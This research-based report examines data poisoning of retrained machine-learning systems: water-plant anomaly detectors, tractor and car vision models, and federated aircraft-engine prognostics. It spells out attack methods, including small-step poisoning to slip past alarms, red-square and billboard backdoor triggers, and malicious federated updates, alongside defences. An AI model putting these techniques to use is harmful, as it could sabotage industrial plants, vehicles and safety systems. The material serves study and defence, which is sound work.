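For a detector without labels, the relevant drift is a change in the readings x. Drift may be abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). A new pump might change the readings overnight, and the seasons might change them every year.

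Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless. Retraining on newer data solved the problem. *METANOIA* (2025) reports that drift can also raise false alarms to an unacceptable rate in detectors that look for intruders on computers, and that some of these detectors retrain under human guidance. Others adapt without that guidance, such as the 2026 drift-aware autoencoder, which learns continuously from unlabelled data.

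If engineers retrained the detector on every sensor reading, it would also learn to accept faults and attacks. Kravchik and colleagues therefore assume that the plant retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. This seems sensible because drift is usually slow and most attacks are not, although an attack can also be slow.

### Small steps past the alarm

Suppose a tank's level normally stays between 80 and 90 cm, and an attacker wants the sensor to report 50 cm while the tank is full. A much simplified detector sets off an alarm when a reading is more than 10 cm from the nearest level in its training data. A sudden reading of 50 cm would set off the alarm because it is 30 cm from the nearest level. The attacker can instead lower the reported level by no more than 10 cm at a time, waiting for the detector to retrain on the false readings after each step.

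| Step | False reading | Lowest level in training data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poisoned reading | 72 cm | 80 cm | 8 cm |
| Second poisoned reading | 64 cm | 72 cm | 8 cm |
| Third poisoned reading | 56 cm | 64 cm | 8 cm |
| Attack | 50 cm | 56 cm | 6 cm |

None of these readings sets off the alarm, and neither do true readings of 80 to 90 cm, which are still in the training data.

A real autoencoder is harder to shift. It uses the same weights to rebuild every reading, so training it on false levels can make it worse at rebuilding true ones. It also rebuilds the level together with the flow and valve positions, which the attacker may not control.

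Kravchik and colleagues express the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let D be the normal training data, P the poisoned readings and A the false readings of the later attack. Training on D and P together produces the weights w(P). The attacker looks for the P that minimises

error(A; w(P)),

subject to

g(P; w(P)) ≤ τ and g(V; w(P)) ≤ τ,

where V is a set of normal readings held back for testing, and g is the smallest error r(t) in an alarm window. The condition on P keeps the poisoned readings below the threshold, because otherwise they would never enter the training data. The condition on V prevents alarms during normal operation, which would bring an engineer to look at the detector. The attack succeeds if g(A; w(P)) is also at most τ.

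The attacker can't set the weights directly, so they have to work out how training will respond to each change in P. The researchers tried two methods. Interpolation moves the false readings towards the attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm, much as in the tank example. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the training process to estimate which small changes would help the attack most. If the poisoned detector began to raise alarms on normal readings, the researchers added clean data until the alarms stopped.

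### Results on seven simulated attacks

The main test used data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant built for research at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The public dataset contains 51 signals, recorded every second during seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's level reading. The recordings don't include the true level during an attack, so the researchers simulated each attack by making the same change to readings from the normal days. For each attack, the detector modelled only three or four related signals, and the attacker controlled one of them.

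The table shows how many poisoned samples interpolation and back-gradient optimisation needed, in that order. L is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder rebuilds at once, and is a separate setting from the alarm window W.

| Attack | False level | Threshold | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises by 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 9 |
| 7 | Jumps above the upper danger level | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 15 / 11 |
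| 16 | Falls by 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 3 / 1 | failed / failed | failed / failed |
| 31 | Drops below the lower setpoint | 0.1 | 11 / failed | 31 / failed | 39 / failed |
| 32 | Jumps above the upper danger level | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 10 |
| 33 | Jumps above the upper setpoint | 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 19 / failed |
| 36 | Drops below the lower danger level | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 32 / 9 |

The researchers also tested L = 20. Across all four lengths, 45 of the 56 combinations of attack, method and length succeeded, and 24 of those needed five samples or fewer. Attack 16 failed under both methods whenever L was 10 or more, but only because the researchers had lowered the threshold to 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.2, attacks 3 and 16 needed one or two samples at every length, because such slow changes already cause little error.

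"Failed" here means the method found no solution within 300 rounds of calculation. In tests on artificial wave signals, the researchers found that with unlimited time they could make the detector accept almost any false value.

Each poison sample is a stretch of readings long enough to cover at least one cycle of the signal, so even five samples can be a large share of the training data. In the artificial tests, each sample covered two cycles and the original training set covered 20, so five samples would make up a third of the combined data. Many of those tests needed several times as much poison as original training data.

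The attack also takes time because the detector retrains after each sample. If a plant retrained weekly, five samples would take five weeks and 39 samples about nine months. Kravchik and colleagues acknowledge that a long attack is more likely to be noticed by a human operator, and that normal drift can make the poison ineffective in the meantime.

### An earlier study with the opposite result

Two of the three researchers, Kravchik and Shabtai, had previously concluded in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) that such detectors were hard to poison. Their detector resisted all ten recorded attacks they used from the same testbed. When they made the false readings less extreme, four attacks got through. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of these. The fourth, attack 31, caused so small an error that it needed no poisoning, and it failed once they lowered the threshold to 0.1.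 They recommended modelling more signals.

The 2021 results cast doubt on that advice. For attacks 33 and 36, the later detector modelled the same four signals that had stopped the poisoning in 2020. The threshold and L were also unchanged, at 0.2 and 2, yet one or two samples were enough to poison it.

The false readings probably explain the difference. Most of the recorded attacks pushed a sensor's reading far beyond anything in the training data. In attack 32, the reported level exceeded the highest normal level by 81% of the normal range. The simulated attacks shifted a reading by at most the width of its normal range, so the false level could match one from the training data but occur at the wrong time. In the artificial tests too, the attacker could make larger changes when the false values stayed within the normal range. Poisoning therefore seems better at hiding plausible false levels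 than impossible ones, though a plausible false level can still make a tank overflow.

The 2020 study also found that the number of poisoned samples needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, whereas in Souly and colleagues' language models it hardly changed. A plant could therefore slow an attacker down by keeping more old, clean readings in each round of retraining, but the detector would then adapt more slowly to real drift.

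### What the attacker has to know and control

In the SWaT tests, the attacker knows the detector's weights, its settings and when it retrains. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. They assume less about the attacker's access. The attacker can replace or reprogram a sensor at a remote site, or send false data down its cable, but can't get into the protected network beyond the controller. A spare sensor may not help, because it is often in the same place and from the same supplier.

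Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to attackers who know less. They prepared poison for one detector and tried it on another, again with artificial signals. When only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) was different, 13 successful attacks also worked with one alternative and nine with another. The paper's text gives these as 13 and nine out of 32 (40% and 28%), but its table shows only 16 original successes, which would make the shares 81% and 56%. When the second detector was a different type of network, none of the 70 combinations tested concealed the attack. The poison reduced that detector's error by a similar amount, but not enough to prevent an alarm.

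Recorded data also can't show how a plant would respond to poisoned readings. In a working plant, the controller responds to each one by opening or closing valves, which changes the other signals and may reveal the attack. To study this, the researchers used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. They devised four attacks in which false readings from one sensor would eventually force the plant to shut down.

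| Attack on the simulated plant | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms with poisoning | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be of much use. So all four attacks worked on a plant that responds to the false readings, but they took far more preparation than the attacks on recorded data. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the other signals would react and another to predict shutdowns, since the poison itself could shut the plant down too early. Both models needed data from many simulated attacks, and the shutdown model for one attack alone drew on 19,537 cases. A real attacker would need a similarly accurate simulation of the target plant or a long period of experimenting on the plant itself, which would risk discovery.

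The 2022 study also included recorded attacks on two other water systems, a physical testbed and a simulation. Poisoning succeeded in 14 of 16 combinations of system, method and length. None of this work took place on a live plant, and Kravchik and colleagues describe their methods as too slow to calculate poison in real time.

### Thresholds, window lengths and false alarms

Lowering the threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps. For attack 7, the number of poisoned samples rose as the threshold fell, until the attack became impossible. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower the threshold to 0.05 without false alarms on the SWaT data.

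That data covers only eleven days at a small research plant, so a plant with seasonal changes might need a higher threshold. The threshold also determines which readings the detector can learn from. If it is too low, real drift will set off alarms and the drifting readings will stay out of the training data, so the detector will keep raising alarms about normal operation. An engineer would then have to approve the new readings by hand.

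Increasing L, the number of readings rebuilt at once, usually made poisoning harder as well. Each false reading then appears in more overlapping stretches and has to fit with more of the readings around it. Across all the attacks in the SWaT dataset, the detector's F1 score fell slightly, from 0.846 when L was 1 to between 0.824 and 0.831 when L was 10 to 40. The researchers didn't report how much of that drop came from false alarms and how much from missed attacks.

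An attacker may be able to bypass this defence. In the 2022 tests, poison designed for a short L usually also worked on detectors with a longer one. However, the researchers added all of that poison to the training data at once, without checking whether each sample would have set off an alarm, so the result may not hold for a detector that filters its data.

Increasing the alarm window W to reduce false alarms also makes attacks easier to hide. Every reading in the window must exceed the threshold to cause an alarm, so an attacker has to keep only one reading per window below it.

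Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors at once, one with L = 2 and the other with L = 22, and counted an alarm from either. On an artificial signal, an attack that needed eight poisoned samples against the short detector and five against the long one needed 62 against both. A slightly smaller attack needed five and three samples against the detectors separately, and 12 against both. The researchers reported no false-alarm figures for the pair, which could produce as many false alarms as the two detectors' separate totals combined.

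Restricting the detector's output range limits what it can learn. The autoencoder's last layer could produce only values between −1 and 1, while normal readings ran from −0.5 to 0.5. The detector could therefore follow normal drift but could never learn to reconstruct a reading far outside the −1 to 1 range, however long the poisoning continued.

### Other detectors and simpler contamination

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of detector on the SWaT data. The team, at Ontario Tech University, mixed recorded attacks into the supposedly normal training data, as might happen if someone mislabelled an archive or tampered with it. They added between 1% and 10% of the amount of clean data. At 1%, this was about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes' worth at one per second. The table shows the results for six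 of the detectors.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Local outlier factor and k-nearest neighbours compare each new reading with the most similar ones in the training data. If that data includes a few recorded attacks, a later attack closely matches them and looks normal. At 1% contamination, both detectors lost more than half of their F1 score. PCA instead describes all the data by a few main patterns of variation, which a small number of added readings hardly changed.

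Despite this robustness, PCA missed 31% of attack readings when trained on clean data, while local outlier factor missed only 14%. A plant that chose PCA as a precaution against poisoning would therefore miss more attacks if nobody poisoned its data.

The results also do not show that PCA would withstand a gradual attack. Ozbek and colleagues added ordinary attack recordings and did not calculate poisoned data to defeat a particular detector. They cite Rubinstein and colleagues, who did distort PCA-based detectors by shifting what the detectors had learned as normal. The comparison covers only one dataset and set each detector's threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which a plant may not have.

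Random noise in up to 10% of the normal readings had little effect on any of the detectors. Random errors largely cancel out, but a gradual attacker pushes every reading in the same direction.

A plant could look for that steady movement by running a copy of the original detector alongside the retrained one. In the tank example, each poisoned reading gives an error of at most 8 cm on the latest detector, but the second is already 16 cm from anything in the original training data. Real drift would eventually set off the old detector too, so each alarm would need an independent check, such as measuring the water level by hand.

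## Tractors and vehicles whose data retrain the manufacturer's model

A manufacturer of tractors or cars retrains its model on recordings from machines it has already sold, whereas a water company owns the sensors whose readings retrain its detector. The manufacturer's training data therefore depend on its customers and on whatever their machines drive past. The manufacturer then sends the new model to the whole fleet, so someone who can influence the recordings of a few machines may be able to change how thousands of others behave.

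### From a tractor's camera to a new model

DTN's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023), an article from the farming press, describes this retraining loop at John Deere. The company's autonomous 8R tractor has six pairs of cameras facing the field. A model on the tractor classifies the pixels in about 100 milliseconds, and the tractor stops if there seems to be an obstacle.

Deere keeps only a sample of the pictures. With the grower's permission, a background program looks for "new and interesting images", and whenever the tractor stops, Deere can upload the picture for training and evaluation. People label the pixels with categories such as dirt, sky and tree, engineers retrain the model, and the tractors receive frequent updates. In 2023 Deere's library held 500 million pictures, about 500,000 of them labeled.

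Retraining on data from the field can make a tractor ignore something. Deere's 8R kept stopping for birds, which the company had not expected in such numbers, so it created a new class called "floaters". The tractor now keeps driving when it detects birds, because they fly away. That was a sensible correction, but if pictures of something that stays put ended up in the same class, the tractors would not stop for that either.

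Deere has also bought SparkAI, a company whose staff look at what stopped a tractor and restart it if nothing is in the way. If the obstacle is real, the farmer decides what to do. DTN doesn't report whether these decisions become training labels. If they do, a farmer who wrongly tells the tractor to continue also mislabels data.

Manufacturers have to select from the pictures their machines take. Deere's See & Spray machines, which tell weeds from crops, carry 36 cameras on a 120-foot boom, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture*. If each camera took one picture a second, a single machine would produce almost 1.3 million in a ten-hour day.

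Software sorts much of the data. Labelbox's *Curating training signal from 1B+ images for farm robotics*, a promotional page from a supplier of labelling tools, describes the system at Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed See & Spray. Models help label the images, and a quality check logs disagreements between models and human experts. Engineers can search more than a billion images by similarity and set rules that automatically add matching new images to a dataset.

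The check for disagreement should help find false labels, but not a planted object in a correctly labelled picture. The automatic rules could even help an attacker, because if one such picture got into a dataset, a rule based on similarity might add others like it.

### What Deere, CNH and Tesla tell their customers

Tesla has been the most explicit about learning from customers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts that "every time the customers drive the car, they're training the systems to be better," according to Axios' *What Tesla knows about you* (2019). Under Tesla's current *Customer Privacy Notice*, however, cars share camera recordings for "fleet learning" only if the customer has agreed, and each recording lasts at most 30 seconds. Cars collect these clips only in limited scenarios, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*.

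Deere's documents are vaguer. John Deere (2024) tells customers that cameras on some products collect images of their operations, and that they can opt out of having their data used for product improvement. John Deere (2026) reserves the right to use data to improve products and develop new ones. Neither document mentions training a model, but Deere's technology chief, Hindman (2023), told the US Senate that the company trains models on its technical assistance data, and the DTN article describes training on pictures from customers' fields.

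In September 2026 Deere introduced JD, an AI assistant that answers questions about a farmer's own data. DTN's *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (2026) reports that the data collected will not train "JD or any other AI system". Taken literally, this would rule out the loop Deere described in 2023, but it may apply only to the records JD uses, such as fuel consumption and yields, and not to pictures from obstacle cameras. Farmers Hot Line's *John Deere Introduces AI Assistant for Farm Data* summarises the principles Deere published alongside the assistant, one of which still allows the company to use farm data to improve machine performance.

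CNH's *Privacy Statement* says that a separate telematics statement covers machine data. In its summary for customers, New Holland, a CNH brand, lists "improve products and services" among the uses of machine and agronomic data, which may or may not include training a model.

### Red squares in a simulated tractor cab

CNH has let outsiders look for weaknesses in its equipment. *Studying cybersecurity in ag equipment*, a short Farms.com article by Flammini, describes work at Dakota State University in South Dakota, where students use a simulated tractor cab with a CNH monitor and other CNH hardware. Austin O'Brien, an associate professor of computer science, told Flammini about a data poisoning experiment.

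The students put a small red square in the corner of pictures that showed a straight row. The system correctly continued to drive straight, but over time it began to drive straight at turns too if the picture contained a red square.

A simplified model shows how this could happen without a single false label. Suppose the system decides between going straight and turning, and the probability of going straight is

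P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r + s)),

where r is the evidence from the crop rows and s is the evidence from the square, which is zero if there is no square. On a straight row r might be 3, so P is 95%. Training on a straight row with a square raises s a little, because that brings P closer to 100%. At a corner r might be −3, so P is only 5% without a square. Once training has raised s to 4, a square at the corner increases P to 73%, and the tractor drives straight on.

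Each training step on a picture with a square changes s by an amount proportional to 1 − P, which is small from the start because the system is already nearly certain about straight rows. Such slow learning would fit O'Brien's remark that the effect took time to appear.

No paper on the experiment seems to exist. Flammini's article is undated and doesn't give the number of pictures, the poisoning rate, or how often the tractor missed its turn with and without the square. It is also unclear whether the students tested a driving model from CNH or trained one of their own on CNH hardware. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, confirms that Case New Holland was a partner in its 2023 student exchange with Dakota State. AI Sweden's *Industrial Immersion Exchange program 2024* lists the company again and links to project presentations, but gives no results.

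The best published evidence for this kind of attack comes from Kalra and colleagues' experiment in a simulated racing game, where red squares added to correctly labelled training frames made a car accelerate. The car's ordinary driving score stayed largely stable until more than 70 to 80% of the accelerating frames contained a square, so a normal driving test could miss heavy poisoning. A square of 5 × 5 pixels, about 0.3% of the image, worked as well as larger ones. These findings make the tractor result plausible, but it was reported without figures and is only a proof of concept.

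### Billboards beside traffic lights

Kalra and colleagues edited image files, and the students seem to have done the same. An outsider would have to break into the manufacturer's systems or a machine to edit these files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested an attack that needs neither kind of access because it changes what the cameras see.

The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a network that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. The network was trained on 24 lights in one town, where it was right 99.57% of the time. In a second town with 37 lights, its accuracy was only 65.51%, which gave the manufacturer a good reason to retrain it there. The new training data contained 12,400 pictures of each colour, taken within 35 metres of a light.

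Before the retraining, the attacker puts electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights. Each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when the light is red and a fish when it is yellow. Honest people label every picture with the light's true colour. The network learns from the lights, but also learns to associate the animals with colours. After the retraining, the attacker switches the animals, so that the cat appears with a green light, the fish with a red one and the dog with a yellow one.

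A network retrained without the attack was right on 98.25% of the test pictures, even though they contained billboards. The table shows how the poisoned networks performed after the attacker switched the animals.

| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy at all lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 (8%) | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 (14%) | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 (24%) | 64% | 73% |
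| 18 of 37 (49%) | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | – |

With nine billboards, the network did slightly worse at the poisoned lights than it had in the new town before retraining. It also applied what it had learned to lights that had no billboard during training. Moving the billboards a few metres or showing different pictures on them made little difference. With a billboard at every light, accuracy fell to about that of random guessing. The lights still had some influence, because a network that followed only the animals would have been wrong every time.

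Retraining fewer layers reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With 18 billboards, accuracy at the poisoned lights was 73.66% when the manufacturer retrained about a fifth of the network's weights, and 62.41% when it retrained all of them. Retraining more layers was the best defence against Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, where the poison was in the original weights, but it increased the damage here because the poison was in the new data.

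The accuracy figures don't separate dangerous mistakes from inconvenient ones. The paper outlines an attack in which a billboard beside a red light shows the animal that the network associates with green, which could send a car into a junction. In the test, however, the billboards showed the animal for yellow beside red lights and the animal for red beside green lights. These pairings might make a car brake for no reason, but they wouldn't lead it to treat a red light as green.

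The paper also doesn't report how the poisoned networks performed when the billboards were in their original order or absent. An ordinary test would use such pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manufacturer would have noticed the poisoning. The experiment took place in a simulated town, and in a real city three billboards would be near a much smaller share of the traffic lights. A system that cropped the image to the traffic light before classifying it would remove most of the billboard. Still, the attack needs no false labels or altered files, so checking for them would not reveal it.

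A trigger can be a movement rather than an object. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), the trigger is the path of a nearby vehicle, and the poisoned model mispredicts where that vehicle will go next. The attacker inserts samples into the training data, but they would look like ordinary traffic to a reviewer.

There is little research of this kind on vehicles. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review, found few poisoning attacks on the systems that autonomous vehicles use. It argues that a poisoned model is unlikely to reach production because it performs noticeably worse, but treats backdoors separately. The attack in *Bait and Switch* is closer to a backdoor in that the attacker chooses when to switch the pictures.

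### Who would do this, and why

CropLife's *Cybersecurity* reports that criminals and foreign states want to disrupt food supply chains or steal agricultural data. Neither aim requires data poisoning. O'Brien told Flammini that someone who got into a tractor's CAN bus, the network that connects its electronic parts, could stop the tractor dead. That is much quicker than waiting for a manufacturer to retrain a model on poisoned data.

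An extortionist would have to convince the manufacturer that a backdoor exists, most likely by demonstrating it. The demonstration would reveal the trigger, and the manufacturer could then train the model to ignore it. Locking a company's computers and demanding a ransom seems easier. A competitor might gain from a rival's unreliable machines, but would risk serious legal trouble for an uncertain effect. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker, such as a state that wants many machines to fail at a chosen time, for example during planting.

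Owners have simpler reasons to falsify data. Sellers turn back odometers and hour meters to deceive buyers about how worn a used machine is. Some owners of diesel vehicles deceive regulators by fitting devices that make a disabled exhaust treatment system appear to work, which saves them money on fluid and repairs. John Deere collects operating hours and exhaust treatment readings from connected machines, so false values of this kind could reach a manufacturer without anyone intending to poison a model.

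Suppose a part typically fails after 6,000 hours, and an OEM trains a model to predict when to replace it. If a tenth of the machines report only half their true hours, the average age at failure appears to be

0.9 × 6,000 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 5,700 hours.

The model then recommends replacing the part 5% too early on every machine, including those of honest owners. The owners who turned back their meters gain nothing from this. Their fraud shows that owners can falsify machine data and have a motive to do so, but it is not evidence that any owner has tried to change a manufacturer's model.

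An owner could in principle benefit from changing the manufacturer's model. A contractor paid by the acre loses money whenever an autonomous tractor stops for a shadow, and might want to train it to stop less often. One farm's pictures would normally have little influence on the model used by a large fleet, unless the way the manufacturer selects training images gave them more.

### How five machines can supply a tenth of the data

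Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 machines in the field and an attacker owns five of them. If every machine supplied the same number of frames, the attacker would control 0.25% of the training data. But the manufacturer keeps only the 20,000 frames that were hardest for its current model, an average of ten per machine.

One common measure of difficulty is the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

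where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. If the model is 99% sure that the way is clear and gives 1% to an obstacle, H is 0.06. If it gives each 50%, H is 0.69. An attacker whose machines keep recording confusing scenes can therefore get far more than ten frames per machine into the set. If each of the five supplies 400, they make up 2,000 of the 20,000 frames, or 10%. That is forty times the attacker's share of the fleet.

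The OEM can limit this by accepting no more than c frames from each machine. An attacker with m machines then controls at most

mc / K

of a set of K frames. With a cap of 20 frames, the five machines supply at most 100, or 0.5% of the set. To get back to 10%, the attacker would need 100 machines.

A limit of 0.5% is a large improvement but may not be enough, given how few poisoned episodes disabled Bühler and Schutera's robot arm. The attacker can also send another 100 frames in each round of retraining, much as poison accumulated in the water plant's detector. The cap should therefore apply to the whole training set as well as to each new batch.

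Selecting hard frames also keeps out some poisoned images. The students' pictures of straight rows were presumably easy for the system, so a program that selects frames by uncertainty would discard most of them. The attacker would have to find scenes in which the right action is to go straight but the model has low confidence, such as a row in thick dust. A program that selects for novelty, however, might choose the pictures with red squares because they are unusual.

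The cap can exclude useful pictures, because these often come mostly from a few machines. If one farm has far more birds than the others, a cap of 20 may discard most of the useful pictures of birds. The OEM could accept more from that farm after someone has looked at them. It should also count all of one owner's machines together, since an attacker's five tractors may well be on the same farm.

Even a strict cap offers limited protection in a small fleet. Deere had fewer than 50 autonomous tractors working in 2023, so one tractor would have supplied more than 2% of the pictures if all had contributed equally. *How Deep Learning and Robotics are Transforming Agriculture* (Padwick, 2024) reports that the company had more than 600,000 connected machines of all kinds by 2024. Five machines would make up less than 0.001% of a fleet that size, and almost all of an attacker's influence would come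 from how the manufacturer selects data.

The OEM also has to know which frames came from the same machine, which can conflict with privacy. Tesla promises that its fleet learning clips are not linked to the customer or the car, which would make a per-car cap hard to enforce on its servers. Each car could limit its own uploads, but an attacker who had altered the car's software could remove the limit. An OEM could instead give every machine a fixed number of anonymous, single-use tokens and require one with each clip. John Deere writes that it sometimes collects data from customers who have opted out and then filters that data out of its product improvement datasets, so at least in those cases it must be able to tell whose data it is when it filters.

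### What a signature on a picture proves

A camera can sign each picture with a private key stored in its hardware, which would expose a red square added to the file later. Including the time and a running number in the signed data prevents an attacker from resubmitting an old picture. Thomas Kuckhoff, a product manager at the automation company Omron, recommends digital signatures for sensor data in Control Design's *AI introduces cybersecurity questions in industrial controls* (2025).

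The sensor itself has to sign its readings. O'Brien warned that hackers could use the CAN bus to disrupt the flow of data on a tractor. If a device at the other end of that network signs the readings just before the upload, someone may already have changed them.

Perfectly protecting a sensor's key doesn't prevent it from signing data from a misleading scene. Every picture of the animal billboards would have carried a valid signature, and a real red board at the end of a straight row might have the same effect as a square added to the file. Satellite positioning has the same problem, because a genuine receiver can calculate and report the wrong position when an attacker transmits false signals. NCC Group's *Agricultural machinery cybersecurity and operational resiliency* warns that this kind of attack, called GPS spoofing, could lead to costly errors in the field.

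Most bad data have accidental causes. Kuckhoff lists dirty sensors, damaged cables and incorrect replacements, and recommends watching for unusual trends and sudden shifts. A correctly signed picture from a camera covered in mud is still a bad training example. Checks for such faults might also reveal a crude attack, but not one in which every picture looks normal.

### Test sets, staged release and rollback

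Pictures from customers' machines make a poor final test of a model, because an attacker may have supplied some of them. Deere describes uploading pictures for both training and evaluation, which suggests that the same fleet can supply both. A manufacturer can keep a separate test set from vehicles that its own staff drive. According to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, Tesla uses sensor data from its validation vehicles to develop, train and validate its driver assistance systems.

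Even a trusted test set would provide little evidence of whether a network had learned to rely on billboards if none of its pictures contained them. The OEM can vary the surroundings, for instance by replacing everything in a picture except the traffic light. If the prediction changes, the network depends on something other than the light. The OEM can run this test without guessing which animal the attacker used.

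Trusted pictures can also help repair a model. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that fine-tuning a poisoned model on a small amount of known clean data greatly weakened backdoors in a range of models. But part of a backdoor may survive if some layers stay frozen during fine-tuning, as with Gu and colleagues' Swedish traffic signs.

In a staged release, the OEM sends the new model to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose it chooses 20 of its 2,000 machines, and the model has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 hours of work. If each machine works ten hours a day, the group completes 1,000 hours in five days, with a 63% chance that the fault appears at least once. For a 95% chance, the OEM has to wait about 15 days. That may be a large part of a planting season, and a trial in spring won't show how the model behaves at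 harvest.

Staged release works well against poisoning that makes the model worse in general, but poorly against a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until every machine has the new model before showing the trigger. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by putting likely triggers, such as unusual signs and coloured boards, in front of the machines during the trial.

If an update turns out to be poisoned, the OEM can send out an earlier version, which may be several releases old if the poison arrived gradually. Kuckhoff advises keeping backups and good records for this purpose. The OEM also has to remove the poisoned pictures from the training data, because they could produce the same fault at the next retraining. If it knows which machine each picture came from, it can delete everything from the suspect machines. If the pictures are anonymous, it would have to search by time, place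 or similarity, and might miss some.

Restoring the old model to the machines can also take time. NCC Group points out that much farmland lacks reliable mobile, satellite or Wi-Fi coverage, so a tractor at work may be unable to receive a patch. The manufacturer therefore also needs a way to disable a faulty function without a connection, such as a switch in the cab that returns the tractor to manual driving.

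## Aircraft engine models trained jointly by several operators

Airlines treat their engine data as a commercial secret and are reluctant to share them with rivals or the aircraft's maker. But an airline with 50 engines has few failures to learn from, so it would gain from a model trained on every airline's data. Federated learning makes this possible by having each airline train the model on its own data and send only the changes in the model's weights to a central server.

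The server can't inspect the operators' data for poison. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one or two dishonest operators could do to a joint model that predicts engine failures.

### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server sends the current weights w to every operator. Operator k trains the model on its own nₖ examples and returns an update δₖ, the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The server then computes

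w_new = w + Σ (nₖ / n) δₖ,

where n is the total number of examples, and sends the new weights out for the next round. An operator with 5,000 of 20,000 examples has a quarter of the influence. This standard method is called federated averaging.

The server never receives the examples, so it can't relabel a sample of them or compare them with maintenance records. It can't verify nₖ either, so an operator could gain influence by claiming more examples than it has. The operators' privacy is also incomplete. *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that updates can leak information about the training data, and proposes adding random noise to the updates.

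### Five updates to one weight

A server can use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. Suppose five operators with datasets of equal size each propose a change, in thousandths, to the same weight. Four honest operators propose 8, 9, 11 and 12. The table shows how the result depends on the fifth operator's proposal.

| Fifth operator | Its update | Mean | Median |
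|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical fleet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker, extreme update | 1,000 | 208 | 11 |
| Attacker, slightly shifted update | 13 | 10.6 | 11 |
| Honest, unusual fleet | 20 | 12 | 11 |

The extreme update ruins the mean but moves the median only from 10 to 11. The slightly shifted update moves the median just as far, and here the mean does better. The median limits how much one attacker can change a weight in a round, but the attacker can stay within that limit and push in the same direction every round. The honest operators would undo some of the shift each time they trained.

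The operator in the last row might fly mainly from hot, dusty airports, where engines wear differently. Its update of 20 would then be honest and useful, but the server can't distinguish it from an attacker's by the number alone, and the median is the same either way. If two of the five operators had such fleets and the updates were 8, 9, 11, 20 and 21, the median would still be 11.

Another rule, Krum, compares whole updates instead of treating each weight separately. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the N − f − 2 nearest others, where N is the number of operators and f is the assumed number of attackers. It then applies the update with the lowest total and discards the rest. In the last row, with f = 1, the two updates nearest to the unusual operator's are 12 and 11, so its total is 8² + 9² = 145. The updates of 9 and 11 have totals of 5 each, so Krum would apply one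 of those.

### Five attacks on four operators

Mitra and colleagues used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines that run until they fail. They divided 200 engines equally among four imaginary operators. In two of the fleets only the compressor wore out, while in the other two the fan could wear out as well.

The model receives readings from 17 sensors over 30 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight). It estimates how many cycles the engine has left, up to 125, and gives a warning if the estimate is 30 or fewer. The researchers trained it for 50 rounds and repeated each test five times.

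In one attack, a dishonest operator swaps the labels "about to fail" and "not about to fail" in its own data. In two others, it trains honestly but multiplies its update by −2 or −10 before sending it, which pushes the model away from what the operator has learned. In a fourth, two operators multiply their updates by −10. The fifth is a backdoor. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in predicted remaining life, in cycles.

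| Attack | Average | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| One operator swaps its labels | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| One operator multiplies by −2 | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| One operator multiplies by −10 | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| Two operators multiply by −10 | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| One operator plants a backdoor | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |

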